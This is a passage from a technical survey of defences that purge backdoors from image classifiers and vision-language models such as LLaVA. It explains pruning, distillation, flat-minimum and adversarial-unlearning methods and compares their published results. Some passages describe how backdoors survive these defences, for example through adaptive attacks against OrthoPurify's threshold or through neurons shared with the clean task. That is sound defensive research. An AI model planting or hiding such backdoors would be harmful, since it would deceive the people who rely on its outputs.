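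| Adversarial neuron pruning | 500 | yes | 74.20 | 9,367 |
| Channel Lipschitzness pruning | 0 | no | 59.77 | none (CPU only) |
| OrthoPurify | 64 | no | 0 | 46 |

The three retraining methods ran on two GPUs and OrthoPurify on one, so the real difference in cost is even larger.

The method needs W_pre, so it cannot be used on many of the models in this field. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on poisoned data, for example, has no clean earlier version to subtract. Yang and colleagues got an ASR of 0% with no loss of accuracy on an ImageNet classifier, but that classifier started from a public pre-trained model.

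Finding a suspect direction also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues applied OrthoPurify to four models fine-tuned only on clean data, and it found directions to remove in all four. Three of the models improved slightly, but LLaVA's question-answering score dropped from 71.03 to 66.93. The paper calls the degradation of clean models negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a four-point loss.

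The default threshold also fails against an attacker who knows the method. When the attacker's training discouraged updates outside the clean directions, the ASR after OrthoPurify was still 91% to 96% over a range of settings. Reducing the threshold from 50° to 20° cut the ASR to 0%, but also lowered a captioning score of about 125 by up to 8.5 points. The defender would have to use the lower threshold as a precaution.

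### Whether all inputs share the same effect

These methods assume, to different degrees, that the trigger's effect is small, much the same for every image and confined to a few directions. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the effect is much the same for every image. Their defence, FIRE, corrects the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. It estimates the average shift a trigger causes at some layer, subtracts it from the activations of a suspicious image, and passes the result through the rest of the network.

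The test used known triggers and 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger. They subtracted the average shift at one of five depths and measured how often the model then gave triggered images their true labels. This measure is stricter than the ASR because a wrong label outside the target class also counts as a failure. The table gives results in percent for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
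|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.84 | 91.12 | 91.66 | 91.63 | 91.33 | 78.64 |
| Blended | 93.57 | 92.97 | 90.18 | 78.83 | 67.64 | 50.55 |
| WaNet | 91.19 | 13.33 | 7.30 | 89.69 | 87.42 | 59.96 |
| Input-aware | 91.28 | 2.66 | 4.24 | 8.84 | 22.36 | 88.13 |

For each attack, subtracting a single shift at the right depth restored nearly all the labels, but the right depth depends on the attack. The Blended trigger's effect is nearly constant across images in the first layer but much less so by the last block. The Input-aware triggers' effects have little in common until the last block, where the different patterns evidently produce a common signal for the target class.

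The results for Blended may be weak in the last block because the trigger sends all images to about the same place in feature space. Images of different classes would then have to move in different directions to get there, so subtracting the average shift could not return each image to its own class. The quadratic programme could have the same problem, since it solves for a single shift using features at about this depth. But it only has to make the model resist movement toward the target class, which is easier than restoring the true label. Its ASR of 1.69% for Blended suggests that a rough description of the movement is enough for this.

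In practice, FIRE has to estimate the shift from images that another detector has flagged as triggered. On the tenth flagged image, it recovered the true label in 42% to 89% of runs, depending on the attack and model. It took about 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, compared with around 1.4 seconds for a method that cleans images with a diffusion model. A false alarm can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, because FIRE accepts the first correction that changes the model's prediction, and the original prediction for a clean image was probably right.

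The evidence that a backdoor occupies only a few directions is mixed. In OrthoPurify's tests on LLaVA captioning, removing the suspect directions stopped all six attacks, while removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left average attack success rates of 37% to 71%. But the suspect directions made up three to seven of the ten examined, which is not obviously "few". When Yang and colleagues kept only those directions and discarded the rest of the update, the attack also mostly stopped working, so the backdoor must also have relied on directions that the model uses for its ordinary task.

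Iwahana and colleagues pruned the features with the largest estimated trigger-activated change (TAC) instead of fine-tuning against the shift. This still left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 46.02% on CIFAR-10. For BadNets, pruning reduced the ASR to 37.74%, but ordinary fine-tuning afterwards brought it back to 100%.

### Input-specific triggers

Input-specific triggers have been among the easier cases for these methods in the tests so far, even though no single pattern describes them. The Input-aware attack gave the most extreme standard score of the six attacks on CIFAR-10, and Iwahana and colleagues reduced its ASR to 0.38% there, 0% on GTSRB and 2.39% on Tiny-ImageNet. Their method operates close to the last block of the network, where FIRE found a common effect for this attack.

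The Input-aware attack is a weak test, however, because Xu, Liu and colleagues reduced its ASR to 0.46% with plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was less effective at removing SSBA, whose trigger also differs by image, from the vision-language models. On LLaVA, clean fine-tuning left SSBA with an ASR of 83.59% for captioning and 94.34% for question answering, while OrthoPurify reduced both to 0%. This is better evidence that triggers with different pixels can share a removable effect on the weights, at least when they all produce the same phrase.

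When an attack has several targets, the trigger's effect has to vary with the image's class. For example, if the trigger makes the network assign each image to the class after its true one, no one class is the target, and the quadratic programme has no single shift to use. BTI-DBF does not depend on a single target class. On a WaNet attack of this kind, it reduced the ASR from 91.86% to 1.72%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 18.03%.

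## Pruning, distillation, flat minima and adversarial unlearning

Researchers usually compare FST, D3 and the estimation methods with mostly older defences based on other ideas of what a backdoor is. Pruning methods treat the backdoor as a set of neurons to remove. Distillation treats it as something that a cleaner copy of the network can correct. Flatness methods link it to a sharp minimum of the loss, and adversarial unlearning treats it as a weakness to certain changes in the input.

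### Pruning neurons that clean images leave silent

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, proposed the oldest of these defences. They built on Gu and colleagues' finding that a trigger fires neurons that stay silent on clean images. A network has more capacity than its task requires, and in their view training on poisoned data uses some of the spare neurons to recognise the trigger. (In a convolutional layer, a "neuron" means a channel, which is one filter together with the map of activations it produces.) Fine-pruning has four steps:

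1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on clean images.
3. Repeat the second step until accuracy falls below a preset level.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images.

Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. It then removes the neurons that respond to the trigger, and the ASR drops. After that, it reaches neurons that clean images use, and accuracy starts to fall. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the ASR dropped only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer. The defender cannot tell when the ASR drops, so the only safe rule is to keep pruning until accuracy falls. Liu and colleagues stopped after a drop of more than 4%.

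The outgoing weights of the trigger's neurons get no gradient from clean images, as with the sticker's feature in the toy street-sign network. If the neurons use ReLU, their incoming weights get none either. Fine-tuning alone would therefore leave these neurons unchanged, while pruning removes them.

Pruning fails when the trigger and the clean task use the same neurons, because removing the backdoor also damages the clean task. Liu and colleagues confirmed this with an attack that forces the overlap. They also pointed out that a backdoor can work by suppressing neurons that clean images activate, or depend on how strongly a shared neuron fires. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) suspected that fine-pruning did badly on their network because the few neurons in its last convolutional layer had to serve both the trigger and the clean task.

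The fine-tuning step helps with shared neurons because clean images activate them and so give their weights a gradient, but this does not guarantee a repair. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and could choose ones near a minimum of the clean loss that keeps the backdoor. They suggested adding noise to the weights before tuning. With enough noise, this would amount to training from scratch, which would remove the backdoor but also everything else the network had learned. FST's random head and D3's distance term are less drastic ways to move the weights away from the attacker's starting point.

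### Pruning neurons that are sensitive to perturbation

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) identifies the trigger's neurons by disturbing the weights. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, so that its output becomes

σ((1 + δ)wᵀh + (1 + ξ)b),

where h is the output of the previous layer and σ is the activation function. Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, both between −ε and ε. Wu and Wang searched for the values that raised the loss on clean images the most. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network at the same ε, and most of the errors went to the target class, although none of the images had a trigger.

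For example, suppose that on a clean stop sign, the sticker's neuron in the toy network has a weighted input of 1 and a bias of −1.2. The sum is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the worst perturbation changes the weighted input to 1.4 and the bias to −0.72, so the neuron outputs 0.68. The head multiplies this by 4, which raises the "speed limit" score from 1 to 3.72. The "stop" score is 3, so the network now misclassifies the sign even without the sticker.

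ANP gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and looks for masks that minimise

αL(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b),

where L is the average loss on the clean tuning set and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's factor. The first term protects clean accuracy. The second lowers the masks of neurons that do damage when perturbed. The procedure is:

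1. Set all masks to 1.
2. Draw random values of δ and ξ for a batch of clean images. Move each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the allowed range.
3. Change the masks by one gradient step on the objective and clip them to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for 2,000 batches.
5. Remove the neurons whose masks are below 0.2, and restore all other masks to 1.

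The usual settings are ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2. ANP never changes the surviving weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, and Wu and Wang say ANP can work with 500 clean images because it learns so few masks, one per neuron.

The cut-off in the last step can decide whether the backdoor survives. In the toy example, the sticker neuron's worst-case output with a mask of m is m + 0.4 − 0.72, which reaches zero at m = 0.32. Lowering the mask further would not reduce the loss on this image, so the mask may stop there. A cut-off of 0.4 would then remove the neuron, but a cut-off of 0.2 would return it to full strength. Wu and Wang found that any cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5 worked for BadNets on four architectures. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the right value differs between attacks, which would explain ANP's uneven results in their tests.

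The perturbation size ε and the number of inner steps also have to be tuned together. Against Blended with ε = 0.1, increasing the inner steps from one to ten lowered the remaining ASR from 65.19% to 0.90%. With ε = 0.4, the same change raised it from 0.46% to 31.34%. Wu and Wang explain that a strong perturbation makes many neurons look suspicious, including ones unrelated to the trigger. Clean networks also have sensitive neurons, and ANP can't distinguish these from the trigger's neurons if both are equally sensitive.

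ANP needs some adaptation to the architecture. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and variance, which would cancel a perturbation that multiplied a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor. In networks that use it, ANP therefore perturbs and masks the scale and shift that batch normalisation applies afterwards. On MobileNet-V2, a small network, the optimisation failed to converge until Wu and Wang halved ε. The results also depend on which layer is pruned. In a four-layer digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second layer brought the ASR down to 0.43%, while removing 150 from the fully connected layer left it at 4.42% and reduced accuracy much more.

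### Pruning weights that unlearning changes most

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, find suspicious neurons by making a copy of the network forget its task. Their Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD) trains the copy to raise the loss on clean images until its accuracy is very low, for example 10% with ten classes. The score of neuron k is the total change in its weights,

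NWC_k = Σ_i |θ_ul,ki − θ_bd,ki|,

where θ_bd,ki is the neuron's i-th weight in the backdoored model and θ_ul,ki is the same weight after unlearning. A neuron whose weights go from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, −0.3, 0.1) scores 0.5.

In TSBD, the defender returns to the original backdoored model, takes the n% of neurons with the highest scores, and zeroes the m% of their weights that changed most. The defender keeps these neurons' other weights because high-scoring neurons often contribute to clean classification too.

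Unlearning triggered images and seeing which neurons change would be a more direct test, but the defender has no triggered images. Lin and colleagues found that unlearning clean images and unlearning triggered images give strongly correlated scores. Their evidence comes from the last convolutional layer of PreAct-ResNet18, with BadNets, Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet at a 10% poisoning rate. They observed that triggered images produce unusually large activations in a backdoored model, and that clean unlearning raises these further. They infer that the larger activations overwhelm those that clean classification needs. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) also flags neurons whose weights change abnormally under unlearning, and gives a similar reason.

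TSBD and fine-pruning target nearly opposite kinds of neurons. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean image gets no gradient during clean unlearning or fine-tuning. Fine-pruning would remove this neuron first, while TSBD would give it a score of zero unless unlearning changed the earlier layers enough to activate it. TSBD's assumption is therefore more plausible when the trigger's neurons also respond to clean images, and the method could fail against a backdoor whose neurons are inactive on clean images.

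In the second stage, TSBD fine-tunes the network to restore accuracy, with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

L(θ) + λ‖∇L(θ)‖.

Lin and colleagues added this penalty because neurons in backdoored models had larger gradients than those in clean models, and because ordinary fine-tuning can bring a backdoor back. The penalty's own gradient involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which is expensive to compute. They replace the full gradient with a mixture of two ordinary ones,

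(1 − α)∇L(θ) + α∇L(θ + r∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖), with α = λ/r.

The second gradient is computed after moving the weights a short distance r in the direction that increases the loss. When α = 1, only this gradient remains, and the update becomes ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation, which FT-SAM adapts.

### Copying the attention of a cleaner network

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) is meant to change how neurons respond to the trigger without removing those neurons. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce some of the behaviour of another (the teacher). Li and colleagues use the backdoored model as the student and make the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of it on clean images.

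The student matches the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image a layer is most active. If F_i is the activation map of channel i, and the layer has C channels, the attention map is

A(F) = Σ_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^p,

where the sum and the power apply separately at each position. Li and colleagues mostly used p = 2, which emphasises strong activations. For example, take a layer with two channels and two positions, where the activations are (1, 1) at the first position and (0, 3) at the second. With p = 1 the attention is 2 and 3. With p = 2 it is 2 and 9.

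The distillation loss at layer l compares the maps after scaling each to length 1:

L_NAD = ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖ ‖,

where T stands for the teacher and S for the student. The student then minimises the ordinary clean loss plus β times the sum of these distances over several layers. In a residual network, Li and colleagues take one map after each group of blocks. Because the attention map adds up the channels, the teacher and student can have different numbers of them.

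NAD trains only on clean images, so it never compares the two networks on a triggered one. Li and colleagues argue that the sum over channels gives the trigger's neurons a gradient even when clean images do not activate them. With p = 2, this cannot be true for a neuron whose activation F_i is exactly zero, because the derivative of |F_i|² is 2F_i, which is then also zero. The attention loss can therefore directly correct only neurons that clean images activate at least a little.

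The choice of teacher limits what NAD can remove. If the teacher were an exact copy of the backdoored student, their attention maps would already match and the distillation loss would start at zero. Once fine-tuning on the labels changed the student, the distillation loss would pull its attention back toward the backdoored model's. When Li and colleagues paired a backdoored teacher with a student they had already fine-tuned, the ASR fell only slightly.

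The student can end up cleaner than the normal teacher, which is only partly clean itself. Li and colleagues suggest that the student's own fine-tuning adds to the effect of the teacher's weaker response to the trigger. The benefit may not last, because the student overfitted to the teacher when they trained it for 20 epochs. They recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images stops improving, after about five epochs, but the defender cannot use this rule to check whether the backdoor is still there.

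A teacher trained from scratch on the clean tuning set has no backdoor to pass on. But with 5% of CIFAR-10, such teachers reached only 61% to 65% accuracy, and the student's accuracy fell too. NAD is therefore weakest when fine-tuning fails to remove the teacher's backdoor and the tuning set is too small to train an accurate new teacher.

Another difficulty is that Li and colleagues set the weight β separately for each attack, which a real defender could not do. They advise raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes NAD's remaining failures to comparing each attention map only with its counterpart in the teacher. Its method also makes the student match the relations between different maps.

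### Perturbing large weights

FT-SAM is based on the observation that neurons with large weights respond most to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues measured response by trigger-activated change and found this correlation in the last convolutional layer for all ten attacks they tested. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly altered these weights. The backdoored model already fits clean images well, so its gradients are tiny and about the same for all neurons.

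FT-SAM minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights:

min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), subject to ‖T_w⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Here ε is a change in the weights, and T_w is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. The constraint limits the relative change, so a large weight can move further than a small one. For a network with 11 million weights, ρ = 2 allows a root-mean-square relative change of about 0.06%.

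Each training step has two parts. The first approximates the worst perturbation with a single gradient step,

ε = ρ·T_w²∇L(w)/‖T_w∇L(w)‖,

and the second updates the original weights with the gradient at the perturbed point, w ← w − η∇L(w + ε), where η is the learning rate. Suppose two weights are 4 and 1 and both have a gradient of 0.1. With ρ = 0.1, the formula moves the first by 0.388 and the second by 0.024, a ratio of 16 to 1. Without T_w, both would move by 0.071.

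The theory about large weights does not fully explain why FT-SAM works, because rescaling a ReLU network can change the size of a neuron's weights without changing any output. FT-SAM's perturbation scales with the weights, so the perturbed loss is also unchanged. The inner step would therefore have the same effect on the loss of the original and rescaled networks, even if the trigger's neuron had large incoming weights in only one of them.

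FT-SAM requires no special architecture, but the defender has to choose ρ. Zhu and colleagues used 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny-ImageNet and GTSRB. A small ρ can leave Blended and the low-frequency attack partly effective, while a large one can reduce accuracy when clean data are scarce.

A large weight does not always receive a large perturbation. In the toy network, the sticker's weight of 4 has zero gradient on clean images, so its ε is also zero. It could get a gradient only if a perturbation elsewhere activated the sticker's neuron. An attacker may also plant the backdoor where the loss is already flat, leaving FT-SAM little to correct. In the D3 paper, Wei and colleagues cite findings that sharpness-aware tuning remains vulnerable to an attacker who designs the optimisation carefully.

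### Leaving a sharp minimum through the head

In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) link backdoors to sharpness more directly. They conjecture that a network that learns both clean and triggered images ends up in a sharper minimum than one that learns only clean images. They measure sharpness on clean data with the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction, and its trace, which sums the curvature in all directions.

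In their tests on CIFAR-10, sharpness and the ASR fell together. A BadNets model's largest eigenvalue, which measures sharpness, was 573.8. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced it to 4.42 and the ASR to 4.87%, while tuning only the head with ordinary gradient descent left them at 556.1 and 98.27%. Karim and colleagues attribute this failure to gradient descent getting stuck in poor minima when it can adjust only one layer. The learning rate may also have mattered, since Min and colleagues tried several and did remove BadNets at high poisoning rates by tuning only the head.

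The association does not show that flatness removes the backdoor, because sharpness can change while every prediction stays the same. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the difference in class scores is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.001 as p rises from 0.9 to 0.999. A network that only became more confident would look flatter by this measure and could still have its backdoor.

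Their method, Natural Gradient Fine-tuning (NGF), trains only the head but changes the direction of each step. It uses the Fisher information matrix,

F(θ) = average of ∇log p(y|x, θ)·(∇log p(y|x, θ))ᵀ,

which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight and each pair of weights. The update is θ ← θ − η·F(θ)⁻¹∇L(θ), where η is again the learning rate.

Dividing the gradient by the Fisher matrix gives relatively larger steps to weights that clean predictions barely depend on. Suppose the matrix is diagonal, with values of 4 and 0.01 for two weights whose gradients are 0.2 and 0.002. Ordinary gradient descent would move the first weight 100 times as far as the second. The natural gradient is 0.05 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the second moves four times as far as the first.

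This could help with a trigger feature that clean images activate only weakly. But if the feature is zero on every clean image, its gradient and Fisher value are both zero. The Fisher matrix then has no inverse, and the standard fix, adding a small constant to the diagonal, still leaves the weight unchanged.

NGF also adds a penalty for moving away from the original head:

(γ/2)·Σ_i F_i·(w_i − w_ori,i)²,

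where F_i is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix at the original head and γ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty holds back the weights that matter most to the predictions and lets the rest move more freely. FST and D3, by contrast, push the whole head away from w_ori.

Training only the head also keeps the Fisher matrix manageable. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that natural gradients require heavy computation because this matrix must be inverted. The matrix has about 26 million entries for the 5,120 weights in the head of PreAct-ResNet18, but would have more than 100 trillion for all 11 million weights in the network. However, training only the head means that NGF cannot change the features, so it cannot repair a fully entangled backdoor, however flat the minimum it reaches.

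### Training against one shared perturbation

Adversarial unlearning searches for a change to the input that causes errors and then trains the network to ignore it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, state the problem as

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n)·Σ_i L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i),

where f_θ is the network and n is the number of clean images. The inner search looks for a single perturbation δ that does the most damage when added to every clean image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right labels. Ordinary adversarial training uses a different perturbation for each image, but a fixed trigger does not change from image to image, so Zeng and colleagues use one δ for all of them. The inner search raises the loss on the correct label because the defender does not know the target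 class.

The obvious procedure is to find δ, hold it fixed while updating θ, and repeat. When Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on one attack, the attack success rate fell erratically and varied widely between runs. Holding δ fixed gives the right gradient only if δ is the exact maximum, and in a neural network the search usually doesn't reach it. A second problem is that the standard way to build a shared perturbation is to add up the perturbations for individual images, and these can cancel each other out.

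Their method, I-BAU, takes account of how δ would respond to a change in the weights. Write H(δ, θ) for the average loss and δ(θ) for the perturbation that the inner search returns. The gradient of H(δ(θ), θ) is

∇_θH + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ∇_δH, with ∂δ/∂θ ≈ −(∇²_δδH)⁻¹∇²_δθH.

In a one-weight example with loss H(δ, θ) = θδ − δ²/2, the loss is largest at δ = θ, where it equals θ²/2. At θ = 2, the slope of this maximum with respect to θ is 2. If the search for δ stops at 1, the first term, ∂H/∂θ = δ, gives a slope of only 1. The second term multiplies ∂δ/∂θ, which is 1, by the remaining slope ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ, which is also 1, so the two terms add up to the correct value of 2.

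This example is unusually favourable because H is quadratic. In general, the formula for ∂δ/∂θ is exact only where ∇_δH is zero, and the correction disappears there. I-BAU relies on the formula being accurate enough where ∇_δH is not zero, and uses an iterative solver to avoid inverting a large matrix.

Each round of I-BAU starts with δ = 0, adjusts δ over several steps to raise the loss, computes the corrected gradient and updates the network. The defender chooses the number of inner steps, the number of outer rounds and the bound C. Zeng and colleagues set C to 10 in L2 norm and report that a large bound had no visible effect on clean accuracy.

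I-BAU assumes one δ shared across images, which does not hold for triggers that vary by image or for WaNet's warp. Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU still worked in case studies with WaNet and the Input-aware attack, but their formulation gives no reason to expect it to work on such attacks in general.

### Training against perturbations that fool both models

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allows a different perturbation for each image. The method keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and repairs another copy by training it against shared adversarial examples, the perturbed images that both models assign to the same wrong class.

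Suppose the toy network had a third class, "yield", and the backdoored model classified a perturbed stop sign as "speed limit". If the model under repair also outputs "speed limit", the example is shared. If it outputs "stop" or "yield", the example is not shared and SAU leaves it alone. If a trigger worked on an image originally and lies within the range of perturbations the defender searches, then any triggered image that the repaired model still assigns to the target class is a shared example, because both models give it the same wrong label.

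Ordinary adversarial training also targets errors unrelated to the backdoor, which can reduce clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues prove that a risk based on shared examples is a tighter upper bound on the backdoor's success than the ordinary adversarial risk. But computing this bound requires knowing the target class and the images on which the trigger works. SAU instead applies the shared-example loss to all clean images and approximates the worst perturbation with five gradient steps, so the bound does not strictly apply to the trained network.

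The inner search looks for a perturbation that raises the loss of both models and keeps their predictions close together. The outer step minimises the ordinary clean loss plus

−log(1 − p_ỹ(x̃)),

where x̃ is the perturbed image, ỹ is the wrong class that the backdoored model gives it, and p_ỹ is the probability that the model under repair gives to that class. (The term is zero when the backdoored model is right.) It falls from 2.30 to 0.11 as p_ỹ falls from 0.9 to 0.1. It pushes the model away from the backdoored answer but not toward the correct one, so a triggered stop sign could end up as "yield". This would count as a success by ASR, though not for a driver.

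SAU depends on the trigger fitting inside the search range. Wei and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 0.2. WaNet's largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10, and SAU removed the backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet the average was 0.348, and SAU failed. A defender could widen the range but would not know by how much, and training against larger changes would probably reduce accuracy further.

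### What each method changes

All of these methods except ANP end up training the network's weights, but they act on different things to get there.

| Method | What it acts on | How | Main choices for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | neurons, then weights | removes channels that are silent on clean images, then fine-tunes | lowest acceptable accuracy |
| ANP | neurons | removes channels that do damage when perturbed | ε, α, inner steps, mask cut-off |
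| TSBD | weights within selected neurons | zeroes those that unlearning changes most, then tunes with a gradient penalty | n, m, penalty strength |
| NAD | features | matches a fine-tuned teacher's attention maps | teacher, β, stopping time |
| FT-SAM | weights | lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights | ρ |
| NGF | weights of the head | rescales each step by the Fisher matrix | learning rate, penalty strength |
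| I-BAU | responses to perturbation | trains against one perturbation for all images | C, inner steps, outer rounds |
| SAU | responses to perturbation | trains against perturbations that fool both models | search range, inner steps, loss weights |

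## Results across attacks, poisoning rates and architectures

FST and D3 removed almost every backdoor in their designers' tests. FST did much worse on some of the same attacks when another group tested it later, and the ranking of the older defences also changes from paper to paper. Much of the variation probably comes from how each group trained the backdoored models and set up the defences.

### The 2023 comparison with FST

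Min and colleagues compared FST with ANP, I-BAU, NGF, a simplified FT-SAM and two variants of their own, FE-tuning and FT-init. They used ResNet-18 and a clean tuning set of 2% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 they ran six attacks at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, plus the blended attack that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress separation, at 0.3%. On GTSRB they dropped the label-consistent attack, which failed to plant a backdoor, and used rates of 0.4% or less for SIG. The table gives averages, in percent, over the 19 settings on CIFAR-10 and the 16 on GTSRB.

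| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 87.8 | 97.4 | 82.2 |
| ANP | 90.6 | 7.9 | 95.0 | 15.7 |
| I-BAU | 91.3 | 21.3 | 95.5 | 10.6 |
| Simplified FT-SAM | 92.1 | 22.1 | 96.2 | 22.8 |
| NGF | 91.1 | 15.0 | 97.5 | 21.6 |
| FE-tuning | 91.5 | 11.8 | 95.2 | 43.9 |
| FT-init | 93.4 | 43.9 | 97.3 | 67.0 |
| FST | 93.1 | 0.5 | 96.2 | 0.4 |

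These averages are recalculated from the individual results because two of the paper's printed averages for CIFAR-10 are wrong. The paper gives I-BAU an average ASR of 54.46% with a standard deviation of 143.15, but 19 numbers between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above about 51. The 19 results average 21.35%. A single mistyped value of roughly 640 would produce both printed figures. Because of this error, the paper's text puts FST 32.16 points ahead of I-BAU on average over the two datasets, when the correct lead is about 15.5 points.

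The other misprint is the average accuracy of the simplified FT-SAM. The paper gives it as 90.07%, but the lowest of the 19 results is 91.02%. The correct average is 92.07%, so FST was ahead by one percentage point, not three.

FST has the lowest average ASR on both datasets, but its lead over ANP on CIFAR-10 comes largely from one setting. Against the label-consistent attack at a 0.5% poisoning rate, ANP left an ASR of 98.17%. Its other 18 results average 2.9%, and its median is 1.44%, compared with 0.26% for FST. Both medians are close to what ordinary misclassification would produce. ANP's results also benefited from the way Min and colleagues chose its mask cut-off. They tried a range of values and reported results with a low ASR, but a defender could not choose this way because they could not measure ASR.

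On GTSRB, ANP's failures were more widespread. It left the ASR above 25% in six of the 16 settings. In one of these, SIG at 0.15%, the accuracy and ASR match the undefended model's exactly, so either ANP changed nothing or the reported figures are a copying error. But ANP was clearly better than FST against BadNets on GTSRB. It cut the ASR to zero at all three poisoning rates and lost at most 0.06 points of accuracy, while FST lost between 1.75 and 4.80 points.

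The FT-SAM results are weak evidence about the method that Zhu and colleagues proposed. Zhu and colleagues had not yet released their code, so Min and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning with a sharpness-aware optimiser. This version may lack the scaling by weight size that distinguishes FT-SAM. Min and colleagues also raised ρ, which sets the size of the perturbation, from 2 to 8 on CIFAR-10 and from 8 to 10 on GTSRB because the original values did not remove the backdoors.

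### The effect of the poisoning rate

Averaged over the six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, the remaining ASR does not generally rise as the poisoning rate falls, so these results don't suggest that low poisoning rates make backdoors harder to remove in general.

| Defence | ASR at 5% poisoning | ASR at 1% | ASR at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 2.4 | 1.8 | 20.2 |
| I-BAU | 30.1 | 10.2 | 24.7 |
| Simplified FT-SAM | 11.5 | 14.5 | 36.9 |
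| NGF | 13.0 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| FE-tuning | 14.1 | 14.2 | 7.2 |
| FST | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The simplified FT-SAM got much worse at a 0.5% poisoning rate, as plain fine-tuning did. But I-BAU had its worst result at 5%, FE-tuning had its best at 0.5%, and NGF hardly changed. ANP's jump at 0.5% comes mostly from the label-consistent attack.

The type of attack made a bigger difference. Every method in this table reduced WaNet's ASR to below 2% at every poisoning rate, though at 0.5% poisoning it was only 16.56% before any defense. ANP, I-BAU, NGF and the simplified FT-SAM left average ASRs of 36% to 45% against the label-consistent attack, while FST left 0.9%.

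Min and colleagues also tested FST at poisoning rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, with four attacks on each dataset. The ASR was 3.33% for Blended at 30% on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.71% in the other 23 settings. Plain fine-tuning also worked at these rates in their tests, and they did not run the other defences at them, so these results show only that FST still works when the attacker poisons more data.

### Other architectures

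Min and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison on three other networks, leaving out some settings on two of them. The table gives the average ASR in percent.

| Defence | VGG19-BN | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.13 | 88.20 | 89.29 |
| ANP | 37.76 | 16.45 | 51.27 |
| I-BAU | 42.10 | 11.79 | 26.91 |
| Simplified FT-SAM | 25.90 | 13.21 | 5.71 |
| NGF | 21.85 | 5.15 | 8.94 |
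| FST | 6.18 | 2.68 | 2.72 |

ANP's results varied the most. On ResNet-18 it cut BadNets' attack success rate to below 1% at poisoning rates of 5% and 1%, but on DenseNet-161 the success rate stayed at 97% or more at every poisoning rate. Min and colleagues kept ANP's usual perturbation size of 0.4. Wu and Wang had to halve it for one of their own architectures, so some of these failures might disappear with other settings.

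For VGG19-BN, Min and colleagues adapted FST by applying the penalty to all the final linear layers. They report no comparable change to the other methods, so the VGG19-BN column compares an adapted FST with methods on more or less standard settings.

FST was not the best method in every setting. On ResNet-50, with SIG at 0.5% poisoning, it left an attack success rate of 9.82%, compared with 0.24% for NGF. With the label-consistent attack at 0.5%, FST left 17.22% and I-BAU left 5.66%. Against the same attack, FST left 13.09% on VGG19-BN and 13.68% on DenseNet-161, but only 1.71% on ResNet-18.

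FST lost an average of 1.46 points of accuracy on ResNet-50 and 2.29 on DenseNet-161. The simplified FT-SAM came fairly close to FST's attack success rate on DenseNet-161 but lost 6.26 points of accuracy there.

### The same defences in a later test

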